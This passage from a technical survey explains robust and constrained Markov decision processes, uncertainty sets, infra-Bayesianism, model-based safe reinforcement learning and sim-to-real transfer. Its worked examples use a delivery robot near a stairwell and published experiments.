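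V(s) = max over actions a of min over P in U(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ × expected value of V(s′) under P].

Here U(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that the designers consider possible after action a in state s. For a safety cost, the maximum becomes a minimum and the minimum becomes a maximum.

Suppose the delivery robot estimates the fall risk on the short route at 0.001, and U contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.019 of that estimate. The distribution that attains the inner minimum shifts 0.019 of probability from the best outcome to the worst, which raises the fall risk to 0.02. That is over the limit of 0.01, so the robot takes the long route.

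To solve the equation, the planner starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess and repeats. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 rounds reduce it a hundredfold. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that this works because, for a fixed policy, the search for the worst model is itself an ordinary MDP in which an imaginary opponent chooses the transition probabilities as its actions.

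The robust equation can give a much less pessimistic bound than the simulation lemma, because it computes how the errors in the set could affect one particular policy. If the only possible errors on the long route are delays, the worst-case safety cost there is 0, whereas the lemma's bound would depend only on the size of the errors.

### Rectangular sets

The equation is valid only if the worst distribution for one state can occur together with the worst distribution for every other state. Sets with this property are called rectangular, because a rectangle contains every combination of its horizontal and vertical coordinates. The distributions vary independently across states in an s-rectangular set, and across both states and actions in an (s, a)-rectangular set.

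This independence makes the problem tractable, because the planner can search for the worst case one state at a time. It also makes the answer conservative, because the set has to contain combinations that cannot happen. Suppose the short route has ten stretches, and the cleaners wax exactly one each day. The fall risk is 0.005 on a waxed stretch and 0.0002 on any other, so the risk for the whole route is about 0.007, which is within the limit. But a rectangular set that allows each stretch to be waxed also allows all ten to be waxed on the same day, for a risk of about 0.049. The robust planner therefore rejects the route, even though its actual risk is always within the limit.

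Assuming independence between actions can weaken a guarantee even more. Suppose two corridors lead to the mail room and one is blocked, but the robot doesn't know which. An s-rectangular set can represent this, and a robot that picks a corridor at random gets through half the time in either model. An (s, a)-rectangular set must include a model in which both corridors are blocked, so every policy has a worst-case success rate of zero. Picking at random never helps with such sets. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that they always have an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the present state.

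The robust equation also undervalues learning, and Grand-Clément gives an example similar to the two corridors. Suppose each successful trip earns 1, the robot returns to its base after every attempt, and γ is 0.9. If the robot tosses a coin before each trip to choose a corridor, its worst-case total is 2.37. If it tosses a coin only once, notices whether that corridor was blocked and uses the open one from then on, its worst-case total is 4.29. The equation doesn't capture this improvement because it takes the worst case separately at every visit, as if the blockage could move.

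Designers might therefore prefer a set that links the states, such as "only one stretch is waxed". *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) cites a 2013 proof by Wiesemann and colleagues that, when such a non-rectangular set is described by linear inequalities, deciding whether the worst-case value of a *given* policy exceeds some number is strongly NP-hard. This means that no known method is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

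A proof that Grand-Clément adapts from Joel Goh and coauthors shows why the worst case is hard to compute. A robot moves between n rooms and earns a reward only in the first. The set contains every model that uses the existing doors and in which, for each room, the probabilities of entering it from all the rooms add up to 1. In all these models, the robot takes at most n steps on average to return to the first room. The worst-case total reward reaches the lowest value this limit allows only if some model takes the robot through every room exactly once before it returns. A fast method for computing the worst case could therefore also be used to decide quickly whether a floor plan has such a tour, which is an NP-hard problem.

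*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the hardness result doesn't apply to linked sets that limit the overall size of the error in a standard norm, and proposes an efficient method for evaluating policies over them.

The agent can also be made less cautious by minimising its worst-case regret instead of maximising its worst-case value. Regret is the loss compared with the policy that would have been best for the true model. A model in which both corridors are blocked then stops mattering, because no policy does well in it. But *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising regret is NP-hard even for (s, a)-rectangular sets.

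### Adding a safety limit

In a robust constrained MDP, the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those whose worst-case safety cost stays within a limit. Rectangular sets no longer make this policy easy to find, because the worst model for the reward can differ from the worst model for the cost.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. It can be pictured as a robot that earns 1 for each step in its work area but must also spend some time in an inspection bay. When the robot tries to go to the bay, it arrives with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and otherwise stays where it is. From the bay it always returns to work. The worst probability for the inspection requirement is 0.25, because the robot reaches the bay least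 often, but the worst for the reward is 0.75, because the robot is away from work more often.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the required discounted time in the bay is 0.1 steps. If the robot tries to go to the bay with the same probability at every step in the work area, that probability needs to be about 42%, which gives a worst-case reward of 1.727.

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to replace the limit with a penalty for each unit of violation and search for the right penalty. In an ordinary constrained MDP, this gives exactly the best achievable reward, a property known as strong duality. In the inspection example, strong duality fails because the best penalty gives 1.755, which no policy of the kind just described can reach.

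The gap disappears if the robot can toss a weighted coin before its first step to decide whether to try for the bay at every opportunity (45%) or never go there (55%). This mixture meets the requirement on average in every model, with a worst-case reward of 1.755. In an ordinary MDP, every such mixture has the same expected totals as some memoryless policy. That policy depends on the transition probabilities, so no single memoryless policy matches the mixture across the whole set of models. An inspector is unlikely to want the mixture, because 55% of robots would never visit the bay.

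Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the Lagrangian method. They take strong duality to follow from Slater's condition, which here means that in every model some policy meets the limit with a margin. The inspection example still has a duality gap, even though it satisfies this condition because a robot that always tries for the bay spends at least 0.22 discounted steps there.

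### Three algorithms and their guarantees

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty weight on the safety cost with a target for the main cost, which the agent wants to minimise. The method tries a target value y and looks for the policy that minimises the larger of two quantities: the amount by which the worst-case main cost exceeds y, and the amount by which the worst-case safety cost exceeds its limit. If the larger one can be brought down to zero, y is achievable and the method tries a lower value next; otherwise it tries a higher one. In tests with five safety limits on randomly generated environments, the method quickly found policies that met the limits at a low main cost, while the penalty-weight method failed to meet them in some settings.

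The paper presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for such problems, but an erratum now withdraws the guarantee. To show that gradient descent, which improves a policy in small steps, cannot get stuck at a bad policy, the proof replaced a set of options with all the averages of those options. Replacing them can change the answer. For example, suppose one player picks y from −1 and 1 to make xy as small as possible, and an opponent then picks x between −1 and 1 to make it as large as possible. The result is 1, but if the first player can also pick y = 0, the average of −1 and 1, the result is 0.

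The guarantee cannot be repaired in general. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give an example with two models and no safety limit where gradient descent stays close to a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy achieves 0.1. They also prove that finding a near-optimal policy under several robust limits is NP-hard, even when the set of models is (s, a)-rectangular. Even deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard.

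Searching for a policy is hard, but checking the safety of one already found is easy for a rectangular set, because the robust Bellman equation gives the policy's worst-case cost for one limit at a time. A policy found by gradient descent may collect much less reward than the best one, but if its worst-case cost is within every limit, it is safe in every model in the set. The remaining danger is that the search fails to find a safe policy when one exists.

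Ma and colleagues' algorithm neither weights the limits against reward nor relies on guesses. If the current policy violates a limit, the algorithm improves the policy on that limit. If the policy meets every limit, the algorithm records the policy's reward as the new target to beat. An earlier version of the paper had a stronger theorem, but it contained an error. The corrected theorem bounds both the loss of reward and the violation of the limits by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the algorithm runs. The second is proportional to the largest total variation distance between any two models in the set, so it does not shrink with further running and is largest when the designers are most uncertain. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a planner which ignores the set and uses one central model should satisfy the same kind of bound, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer their algorithm.

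In one experiment, a robust planner and an ordinary planner were trained in a small grid world where moves always succeeded, then tested with moves that could slip. The robust planner learned a longer path away from the obstacles, while the ordinary planner took the shortest one. In another experiment, the planners had to drive an underpowered car up a hill without breaking a speed limit. With gravity raised by 20%, the ordinary planner broke the limit much more often than the robust one.

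Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, minimise the larger of two quantities, the worst violation of any limit and the main cost divided by a large constant. While a limit is broken, the violation is usually larger, so the algorithm reduces it first. They prove that the resulting policy breaks no limit and comes within ε of the best main cost after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². This doesn't contradict the hardness result only because the theorem relies on strong assumptions, two of which are important here.

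- Every probability p in the set must satisfy γp ≤ βp₀, where p₀ is the corresponding probability in the central model and β is less than 1. Ganguly and colleagues explain this as excluding outcomes that the central model considers impossible. For γ = 0.99, however, it also means that no probability can be more than about 1% higher than in the central model. A fall risk of 0.001 could rise only to 0.00101.
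- The best policy must stay below every limit by a known margin. In an ordinary constrained MDP, the best policy has slack only if the limit makes no difference. The same is true for (s, a)-rectangular sets when the agent may start in any state, since Kitamura and Ghosh's paper shows that gradient descent on a single worst-case cost has no bad policies to get stuck at. The theorem therefore covers problems in which the designers could have left the limit out.

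Without the margin, the theorem allows violations of up to ε and needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. The algorithm did well in tests that did not enforce the assumption about β or use a known margin. In one test, with a swimmer in a river that gets more dangerous downstream, it found a policy within the safety limit and the epigraph method did not. It was also about two to six times as fast as the epigraph method across four environments.

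Exhaustive search is sometimes feasible for a finite list of models, despite the hardness results. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines a logic solver with a program that evaluates MDPs. The tool either finds a policy that reaches a required value in every model or proves that none exists, and it solved many benchmarks that earlier tools could not.

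### Building the set from data

Engineers usually estimate each transition distribution from trials and then include in the set every distribution within some distance of the estimate. Because the trial data are random, the set may not contain the true model. The probability that it does is called its coverage probability. If this is 95%, then with a probability of at least 95% the policy's real value is no worse than its computed worst case. This follows because, whenever the set contains the true model, the real value is one of the values whose minimum the planner computed.

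This argument works even though the agent chooses its policy after seeing the data, because a set that contains the true model gives a valid worst case for every policy at once. It therefore avoids the selection effect that misled the planner with 100 routes, provided that the coverage probability applies to all the estimates jointly.

Suppose the delivery robot has made 100 trips past the stairwell without a fall. For a single route chosen in advance, this gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the risk of a fall, so the uncertainty set for the risk runs from 0 to 3%. A planner that used the most likely value, 0, would take the short route. The robust planner uses 3%, which is three times the allowed risk, so it takes the long route.

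To bring the upper end below 1%, the robot needs 299 trips without a fall, or 473 trips if it falls once. Many safe routes would fail this test. If the real risk is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of completing 299 trips without a fall is only 22%.

The 95% is how often the procedure works, not the probability that a route that passed is safe. If every route in a building had a real risk just above 1%, about one in twenty would pass, and all of those would be over the limit.

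A model with many uncertain transitions needs more data for each one. For 95% joint coverage over 1,000 transitions, the number of clean trials per transition rises from 299 to 986, which brings the total to nearly a million trials.

The measure of distance also matters, sometimes more than the size of the set. Ganguly and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the central model, as do some of the epigraph tests. By this measure, a distribution that gives any probability to an outcome is infinitely far from one that gives it none. If the engineers take the raw record of 100 clean trips as the central model, the set contains no model with falls, however large they make it, and the robust planner goes straight past the stairwell. A total variation set can include models with falls. So can a Kullback–Leibler set with the two distributions swapped, which gives the same 3% limit as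 before if the engineers choose the right size for it.

### When the real environment is outside the set

A robust guarantee is still conditional, but it requires only that the real environment belong to the set. This condition can fail if the data are unrepresentative by chance or if the environment changes. If the cleaners start using a new wax after the 299 trips, for example, those trips are evidence only about the floor with the old wax.

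If the real environment is outside the set but within a total variation distance d of some model in it, the real cost is at most the worst-case cost over the set plus the simulation lemma's bound for d. But a robust planner, like an ordinary one, tends to use all the cost the limit allows, so even a small excess may break the limit. If the highest risk in the set is 0.01 and the new wax raises the real risk to 0.012, the robot is over the limit by 0.002.

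The fire door that the cleaners prop open on Fridays is a much worse case. If no model in the set contains the door, the distance to the nearest model may be close to 1 on a Friday, which makes the bound vacuous. A larger set helps only if someone thinks to add the door, and a set that included every conceivable event would rule out the long route too.

Robot engineers often settle for a collection of simulators with varied physical parameters, as in domain randomization and a more cautious variant, SPiDR. They can also test a finished policy directly on real data, which requires no uncertainty set.

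### Infra-Bayesianism

Bayesian learning theory has a similar problem. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. The standard theorems about such agents assume that one of the hypotheses is the true environment. A robot in an office building cannot realistically satisfy this assumption, because a complete model of the building would have to include the people in it and the robot's own computer.

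Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to prove results without assuming that one of the agent's hypotheses fully describes its environment. In their theory a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. For example, suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent. A Bayesian agent has no true hypothesis about this sequence, but an infra-Bayesian agent can have the true hypothesis that the even bits are 0 and the odd bits could be anything, and can learn to bet on the even bits.

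As in a robust MDP, the agent picks the policy with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. But it starts with many sets, each a hypothesis about the environment, and has to learn which of them fit. The aim is to prove a regret bound, which here means that if the environment fits one of the hypotheses, the agent's average result will approach or exceed what that hypothesis guarantees.

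Learning can conflict with worst-case planning. If the agent just updates every distribution in the set after an observation, its original plan may no longer look best, even though the agent had allowed for that observation. Kosoy and Appel's update rule keeps the original plan optimal by weighting each distribution by the probability it gave to the observation and adding a term for what the agent would have received if the observation had turned out differently.

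The theory has since produced regret bounds. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy gives an algorithm and a bound for repeated choices between options, where each option has an unknown set of possible outcome distributions. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to MDPs with few states, which are still far simpler than an office building, and doesn't address how to compute the agent's choices efficiently.

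Infra-Bayesianism weakens the assumption about the true environment but still requires the environment to fit one of the hypotheses. The hypothesis that anything could happen always fits, but it guarantees nothing. If the fire door is shut in all the robot's more informative hypotheses about the short route, the theory gives no useful bound for that route on Fridays. A hypothesis that covers only the long route could still be true, and the robot could rely on it. But a regret bound limits only the total loss over many rounds, so the robot might fall several times before it learned to take the long route, and if a fall destroyed it, there would be no later rounds to make up the loss.

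## Experiments with planners that learn their world models

Worst-case bounds usually exceed the damage that a wrong model does in practice. To measure the actual damage, researchers have an agent learn a model of a video game or a simulated robot and train or plan in that model. They then run the resulting policy in the original simulator, which stands in for the real environment. The difference between the policy's scores in the learned model and in the simulator is the effect of the model's errors on that policy.

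### Exploiting a learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. One neural network learned to compress each screen image into a short code. A second learned from random play to predict the next code and whether the player dies. The two networks together formed a playable copy of the game, and a very small controller trained only in that copy.

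In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters in the copy from firing. If a fireball started to form, the controller could move in a way that extinguished it. These tricks don't work in the real game. The copy was crude and got the number of monsters wrong. The controller also received the second network's internal memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

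They addressed this by adding randomness. The second network outputs a probability distribution, and a temperature setting controls how much samples from it vary.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the end in the copy but did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which averages 210. A trick that needs one exact prediction stops working when the predictions vary, so at a temperature of 1.15 the controller had to learn to dodge, and it did better in the real game than in the copy. Adding more randomness made the result worse.

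Scores in the learned copy of the game fall steadily as the temperature rises, so they can't be used to find the best setting, 1.15. Finding it required runs in the real game, which are harmless in Doom but would be unsafe for an agent near a stairwell.

### Ensembles, short predictions and penalties

Later methods try to keep the planner away from the parts of the model that are wrong. Many, including PETS, a widely used planner from 2018, train an ensemble of networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful. Elsewhere they have to extrapolate and tend to differ, so the spread of their predictions is a rough sign of missing data. A plan that exploits an error in one network tends to fail in the others. But the spread doesn't reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

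*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which limits how far an error can grow. The agent picks a state it has already visited, uses the model to predict a few steps from there under its current policy, and adds these steps to its training data. With a model error of 0.01 per step, a five-step prediction diverges from reality with a probability of at most 4.9%, whereas a 1,000-step prediction may be almost certain to diverge. A learned estimate of future reward covers the rest of the task. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, once designers trust the model, the agent often trains on 5 to 20 predicted steps for every real one, and the real steps limit the effect of the model's bias.

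*When to Trust Your Model* reports that MBPO avoids model exploitation, but *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) argues that MBPO cannot stop a policy from relying too much on the model's extrapolations. The 2020 paper proposes a method that predicts only one step at a time, from starting states chosen for variety. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the predictions accordingly.

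Short predictions help less with safety than with reward, because an accident may happen after the prediction ends. Wang and colleagues point out that a useful short prediction doesn't establish that a safety condition holds over a long horizon. If the delivery robot needs twenty steps to get from the lift to the stairwell, no five-step prediction that starts at the lift can include a fall. A prediction that starts closer to the stairs can include one, but only if the robot has already been there.

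MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization), from 2020, is for agents that have to learn from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. It replaces the predicted reward r with

r − λu(s, a),

where u measures the model's uncertainty about action a in state s, and λ is a weight. For u, MOPO takes the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts. Suppose a familiar route has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and an unfamiliar shortcut has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 10, the agent compares 7 with 5 and takes the familiar route. With λ = 1, it compares 7.9 with 9.5 and takes the shortcut.

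If the penalty is always at least as large as the effect of the model's real error, a plan's real total is never lower than its penalised total. But the real error is unknown, and the ensemble's spread is only a substitute for it. Wang and colleagues cite a later method, COMBO, whose developers found cases where such uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to hurt performance. They add that uncertainty estimates can be right on average and still wrong for the plans that a planner selects, which is another case of the selection effect.

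### Safety limits in learned models

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to safety costs. Their method, CAP, adds the penalty to the predicted cost, so that an uncertain plan looks more dangerous. It rests on a version of the simulation lemma. For costs between 0 and 1 per step, the result amounts to

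real expected cost ≤ modelled expected total of [c(s, a) + γu(s, a)/(1 − γ)],

where c is the cost and u(s, a) is at least the total variation error of the model for that state and action. The ordinary lemma uses the largest error anywhere. This one charges a policy only for errors in the places it visits in the model, so bad data about the stairwell don't count against the long route.

When there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can calculate a suitable u from how often it has tried each action. With N states, A actions, K rounds of training and n trials of the action in that state, it is

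u = √( (N/8n) × ln(4KNA/δ) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the planner computes during training then meets the real limit. The guarantee does not cover the initial data collection, when the agent acts at random.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty may be so large that no policy satisfies the limit. They tested CAP in 100 random grid worlds with 64 cells each, collecting 500 samples in each of 30 rounds. If there are four actions and δ is 0.05, u stays above 1, the largest possible error, until the agent has tried an action about 107 times in a given cell. The 30 rounds provide an average of only about 59 samples for each combination of cell and action. In practice, therefore, CAP uses a penalty of κ/√n, raising κ after each round if the real cost was over the limit and lowering it otherwise.

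With the adjustable penalty, CAP didn't break the limit in any of the 100 grid worlds. The version with no penalty broke it most often. Versions with a fixed κ met the limit on average from the second round on, but individual violations continued. This result is good evidence for the adjustable penalty, though the theorem doesn't cover that penalty.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for continuous states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode, including those in which the agent is still learning.

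1. The agent starts with at least one policy that its designers know to be safe.
2. It fits a model that attaches a margin of error to every prediction.
3. It computes a policy's highest expected cost over all models within those margins, and accepts the policy only if that cost is within the limit.
4. Among the accepted policies, it runs the one that leads to the states where the model is least certain. The new data shrink the margins, so more policies pass.

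This is a robust guarantee whose uncertainty set shrinks during learning, and it also depends on the real environment being in the set. The proof assumes that the cost function is known, that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, and that the dynamics are smooth, with a known bound on how irregular they can be. The edge of a staircase violates the smoothness assumption, since moving a wheel by a centimetre can make the robot fall.

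The algorithm in the theorem is hard to run on continuous problems, so the experiments approximate it. On two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates its own margins of error. Over ten episodes of learning, ActSafe incurred no safety cost but earned a lower reward than a version that ignored the margins, which did incur safety cost. For tasks with camera images, the researchers used an ensemble of neural networks and a MOPO-style penalty whose weight they set by hand. They let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps with no safety limit, because they considered it impractical to keep an untrained network safe. After this warm-up, ActSafe broke the limit much less than the methods they compared it with.

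*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) requires its agent to satisfy the cost limit in its learned model, and measures experimentally how well this carries over to the actual environment. It offers no theorem. One version samples 500 plans of 15 steps each, scales each plan's predicted cost up to a full episode, and discards the plans that exceed the limit. Another trains a policy in advance on predicted experience and penalises it for predicted cost.

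On most camera tasks, Huang and colleagues set the cost limit at 2.0, although they wanted zero cost. Their learned cost model tends to predict a small positive cost even where the agent is safe, so with a limit of zero, the planner might reject every plan. An average error of 0.002 per step adds up to 2.0 over an episode of 1,000 steps.

The table shows results from CAP and SafeDreamer on larger tasks. The cost is the number of bad steps per episode, such as steps where a wheel skids. For the running robot, the cost measures speed instead.

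| Method and task | During training | Average cost after training |
|---|---|---|
| CAP, running robot | 1.7 of 100 episodes over the limit | 144.3 (limit 152) |
| CAP, car racing | 93.3 of 200 episodes over the limit | 0.4 (limit 0) |
| SafeDreamer, car racing | Cost near zero within 200,000 steps | 0.04 |
| SafeDreamer, Formula One track | Cost near zero after 1.5 million steps | 0.43 |
| SafeDreamer, driving in traffic | No figure | 2.2 |

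CAP's violation rate rose from zero in the grid worlds to about 2% and then 47%. The racing task's limit of zero accounts for part of the increase, since the car can't learn what makes it skid without skidding. FOCOPS, which learns without a model, did worse, violating the limit in 172 of its first 200 racing episodes.

SafeDreamer's final costs are much lower than those of DreamerV3, the system it extends, which ignores safety. On the racing task, DreamerV3 skidded for 580 steps per episode, and SafeDreamer avoided almost all of this while losing less than 2% of the reward. But in traffic it still spent about two steps per trip in a collision or off the road, though it was tested on the road it had trained on. In ActSafe's experiments, SafeDreamer was generally less safe than ActSafe when both used the same ratio of training updates to experience, so its record may depend on how much it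 trains.

ActSafe also tests what happens when the environment changes. The agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulator, and then the researchers altered the gearing of its motors and the damping of the floor. Without the uncertainty penalty, or without an optimiser designed to keep the policy inside the limit, the agent did not always stay safe after the change. The penalty sometimes reduced its reward. This kind of test can measure how much a given change raises or lowers the cost. But the researchers chose the change and could count violations in the altered simulator. The operator of the delivery robot doesn't know how slippery the floor by the stairwell is and can't find out from a simulator experiment.

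### Wrong predictions and wrong costs

A violation can come from a wrong prediction or from a fault elsewhere in the system. Wang and colleagues divide the system into six stages: data and observations, state and memory, dynamics, evaluation and planning, action and control, and feedback and updates. They assign a failure to the earliest stage with a safety-relevant error and treat later stages as only passing that error on.

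Suppose the delivery robot knocks someone over in a corridor.

- If the model predicted a clear path despite good data about such corridors, the failure belongs to dynamics.
- If the robot had no data about people in corridors, the failure belongs to data, although the symptom is the same wrong prediction.
- If the model predicted the collision correctly but the cost function gave it a cost of 0, the failure belongs to evaluation.

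When a cost is too low, the error can be in either the dynamics or the evaluation. If the designers specified the hazard correctly and the learned model underestimated it, the error is in the prediction. A collision alone isn't enough to tell which case applies, which also requires records of what the robot observed, predicted, planned and did.

CAP and ActSafe are designed for wrong predictions, because their penalties grow with uncertainty about what will happen next. SafeDreamer's limit of 2.0 also allows for wrong predictions, in this case of the cost. Its experiments suggest that the model's quality matters a great deal. When Huang and colleagues dropped the part of the training that makes the model reproduce its camera images, the cost stopped falling. Giving more weight to the rare unsafe examples when training the cost model seemed to help. On tasks with simpler sensor readings, the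 agent calculated the cost from the predicted readings instead of using the cost model, and there the limit could be zero.

Huang and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur even when the predictions and the cost function are correct. If a hazard lies more than 15 steps away, the planner never considers it. This is a planning failure in the six-stage scheme.

None of these experiments could reveal a wrong cost function, because the same function is used to guide the agent and to count violations. In the racing task, a car that rolls off the track without skidding has a cost of 0. For the running robot, a speed limit is used as a proxy for damage, so a fall at low speed also has a cost of 0. Even with the right cost function, an agent can stay within the cost limit and still hit things, as in ActSafe's camera tasks, which allow a cost of 25 per episode.

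### Safety filters on learned models

A safety filter overrides a planner's actions only when they look dangerous. Recent filters for robots with cameras use a latent model that, much like the copy of Doom, predicts compressed codes of the images. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) explains how such a filter works and what happens when its model is wrong.

First, a classifier learns from labelled examples to give each code z a safety margin l(z), which is negative if the robot has already failed. The filter also needs to know whether a failure is still avoidable. It therefore uses a safety value V, which satisfies

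V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) },

where z′ is the code that the model predicts for the next step. V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the margin is 0.6 now and would fall to 0.2 even with the best braking, V is 0.2. If V is negative, the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. The filter predicts the result of the planned action and lets it through if the value there is above a small threshold. Otherwise a backup policy takes over.

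A neural network learns V from sequences that the model predicts, so V inherits the model's errors. Suppose a car needs four steps to turn away from an obstacle. The model predicts that the car will travel 4 metres in that time, but on a slippery patch it travels 6. When the car is 5 metres away, V is still positive, so the filter lets it drive on even though it can no longer avoid the collision.

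Cao and Bansal simulated a car that moves 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone, which was missing from the training data. Two existing ways of making a filter more cautious, UNISafe and ACoFi, didn't react in time, and the car crashed with both. UNISafe treats a state as unsafe if an ensemble's predictions disagree there, but in the slippery zone the predictions still agreed and were all wrong. ACoFi compares the learned safety value with the target used to train it, but both come from the same wrong model, and for several steps the comparison showed no problem.

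At each step, their own filter measures the distance between the code that the model predicted and the code inferred from the new camera image. It calculates a radius from recent distances and uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction. When the predictions are good, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

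A rule called adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. The designers choose how often the error may exceed the radius, for example on 20% of steps. After each step where the error exceeds it, the rule moves to a higher percentile of the recorded errors, and after every other step, to a slightly lower one. A cap set from earlier test runs limits the radius.

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings from their simulated robot arm, there is at least a 95% probability that this happens in at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of the steps in an episode of T steps. The bound is 47% for 100 steps and vacuous for 24 steps or fewer. It limits prediction errors rather than accidents, and they state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee. The bound also assumes that the new run resembles the earlier test runs, which may be false once the filter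 starts to intervene.

The experimental results are better than the bound. In simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the model's natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures of the methods tested. When the researchers made the model worse by changing the length of its time step or feeding it old images, the new filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures, mainly because UNISafe often stalled the arm. In 480 runs on a real arm, the researchers replayed recorded attempts to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Half of the runs replayed failed attempts, which the filter had to rescue, and the other half replayed successful ones, which it had to avoid spoiling. With images ten frames old, the new filter rescued twice as many failed attempts as the best of the other filters.

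Comparing predictions with observations is better than comparing a model with itself, but the comparison isn't fully independent because the network that infers the code from the camera image also takes the model's prediction as an input. The comparison may therefore understate the error. If the code leaves out something important, such as whether the fire door is open, the predicted and inferred codes can match while the robot rolls towards the stairs. The filter also reacts only after a prediction has failed. The simulated car had room to turn after its first few wrong predictions, but a robot would have no room if its first wrong prediction came at the top step.

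## Transfer from simulators to physical robots

For a robot that learns in a simulator, the simulator is the world model, and the difference between it and the physical environment is the sim-to-real gap. Engineers accept the gap because a simulated robot can crash thousands of times without damaging anything, and because a modern simulator can run through hours of experience in minutes. The resulting policy may have to be safe the first time it runs on hardware.

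The usual remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers train one policy to do well across many simulators with different values for physical parameters such as mass and friction. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives the training objective as a double average, first over outcomes in a simulator with parameters ξ and then over the distribution the engineers draw ξ from. *ZEST* (2026), a method for teaching robots athletic skills, also adds noise to the sensor readings and pushes the simulated robot at random moments. Its developers randomized carefully because too much variety can make a policy overly cautious or aggressive.

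Domain randomization works well in practice but has little theory behind it. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds on its sim-to-real gap assume a finite number of possible actions, whereas a motor command can usually take any value in a range.

### How an average can hide a violation

Suppose the delivery robot trains in simulators with different floors. In half of them the short route has a fall risk of 0.002, and in the other half, where the floor is waxed, the risk is 0.018. The average is 0.01, which just meets the limit. That average is right for a fleet spread across many buildings with the same mix of floors, but a robot that works only in a building with waxed floors has a risk of 0.018 on every trip.

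The average cost across simulators is also too low if they all underestimate it. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions, A and B. Either may lead to a state where every later step earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. Suppose that A leads there with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.50 in every simulator, while the real probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a cost limit of 54.45, A's expected cost in the simulators is exactly 54.45, so the planner chooses A for its higher reward. A's real expected cost is 59.4, even though every simulator's probabilities were within 0.05 of the real ones. B would have stayed within the limit.

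Randomizing simulator parameters over a wider range doesn't necessarily make a policy safe after transfer. In a simulated driving task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the resulting policy still exceeded the cost limit in the test simulator.

### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues prove a version of the simulation lemma for domain randomization:

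real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) × average distance between simulated and real dynamics.

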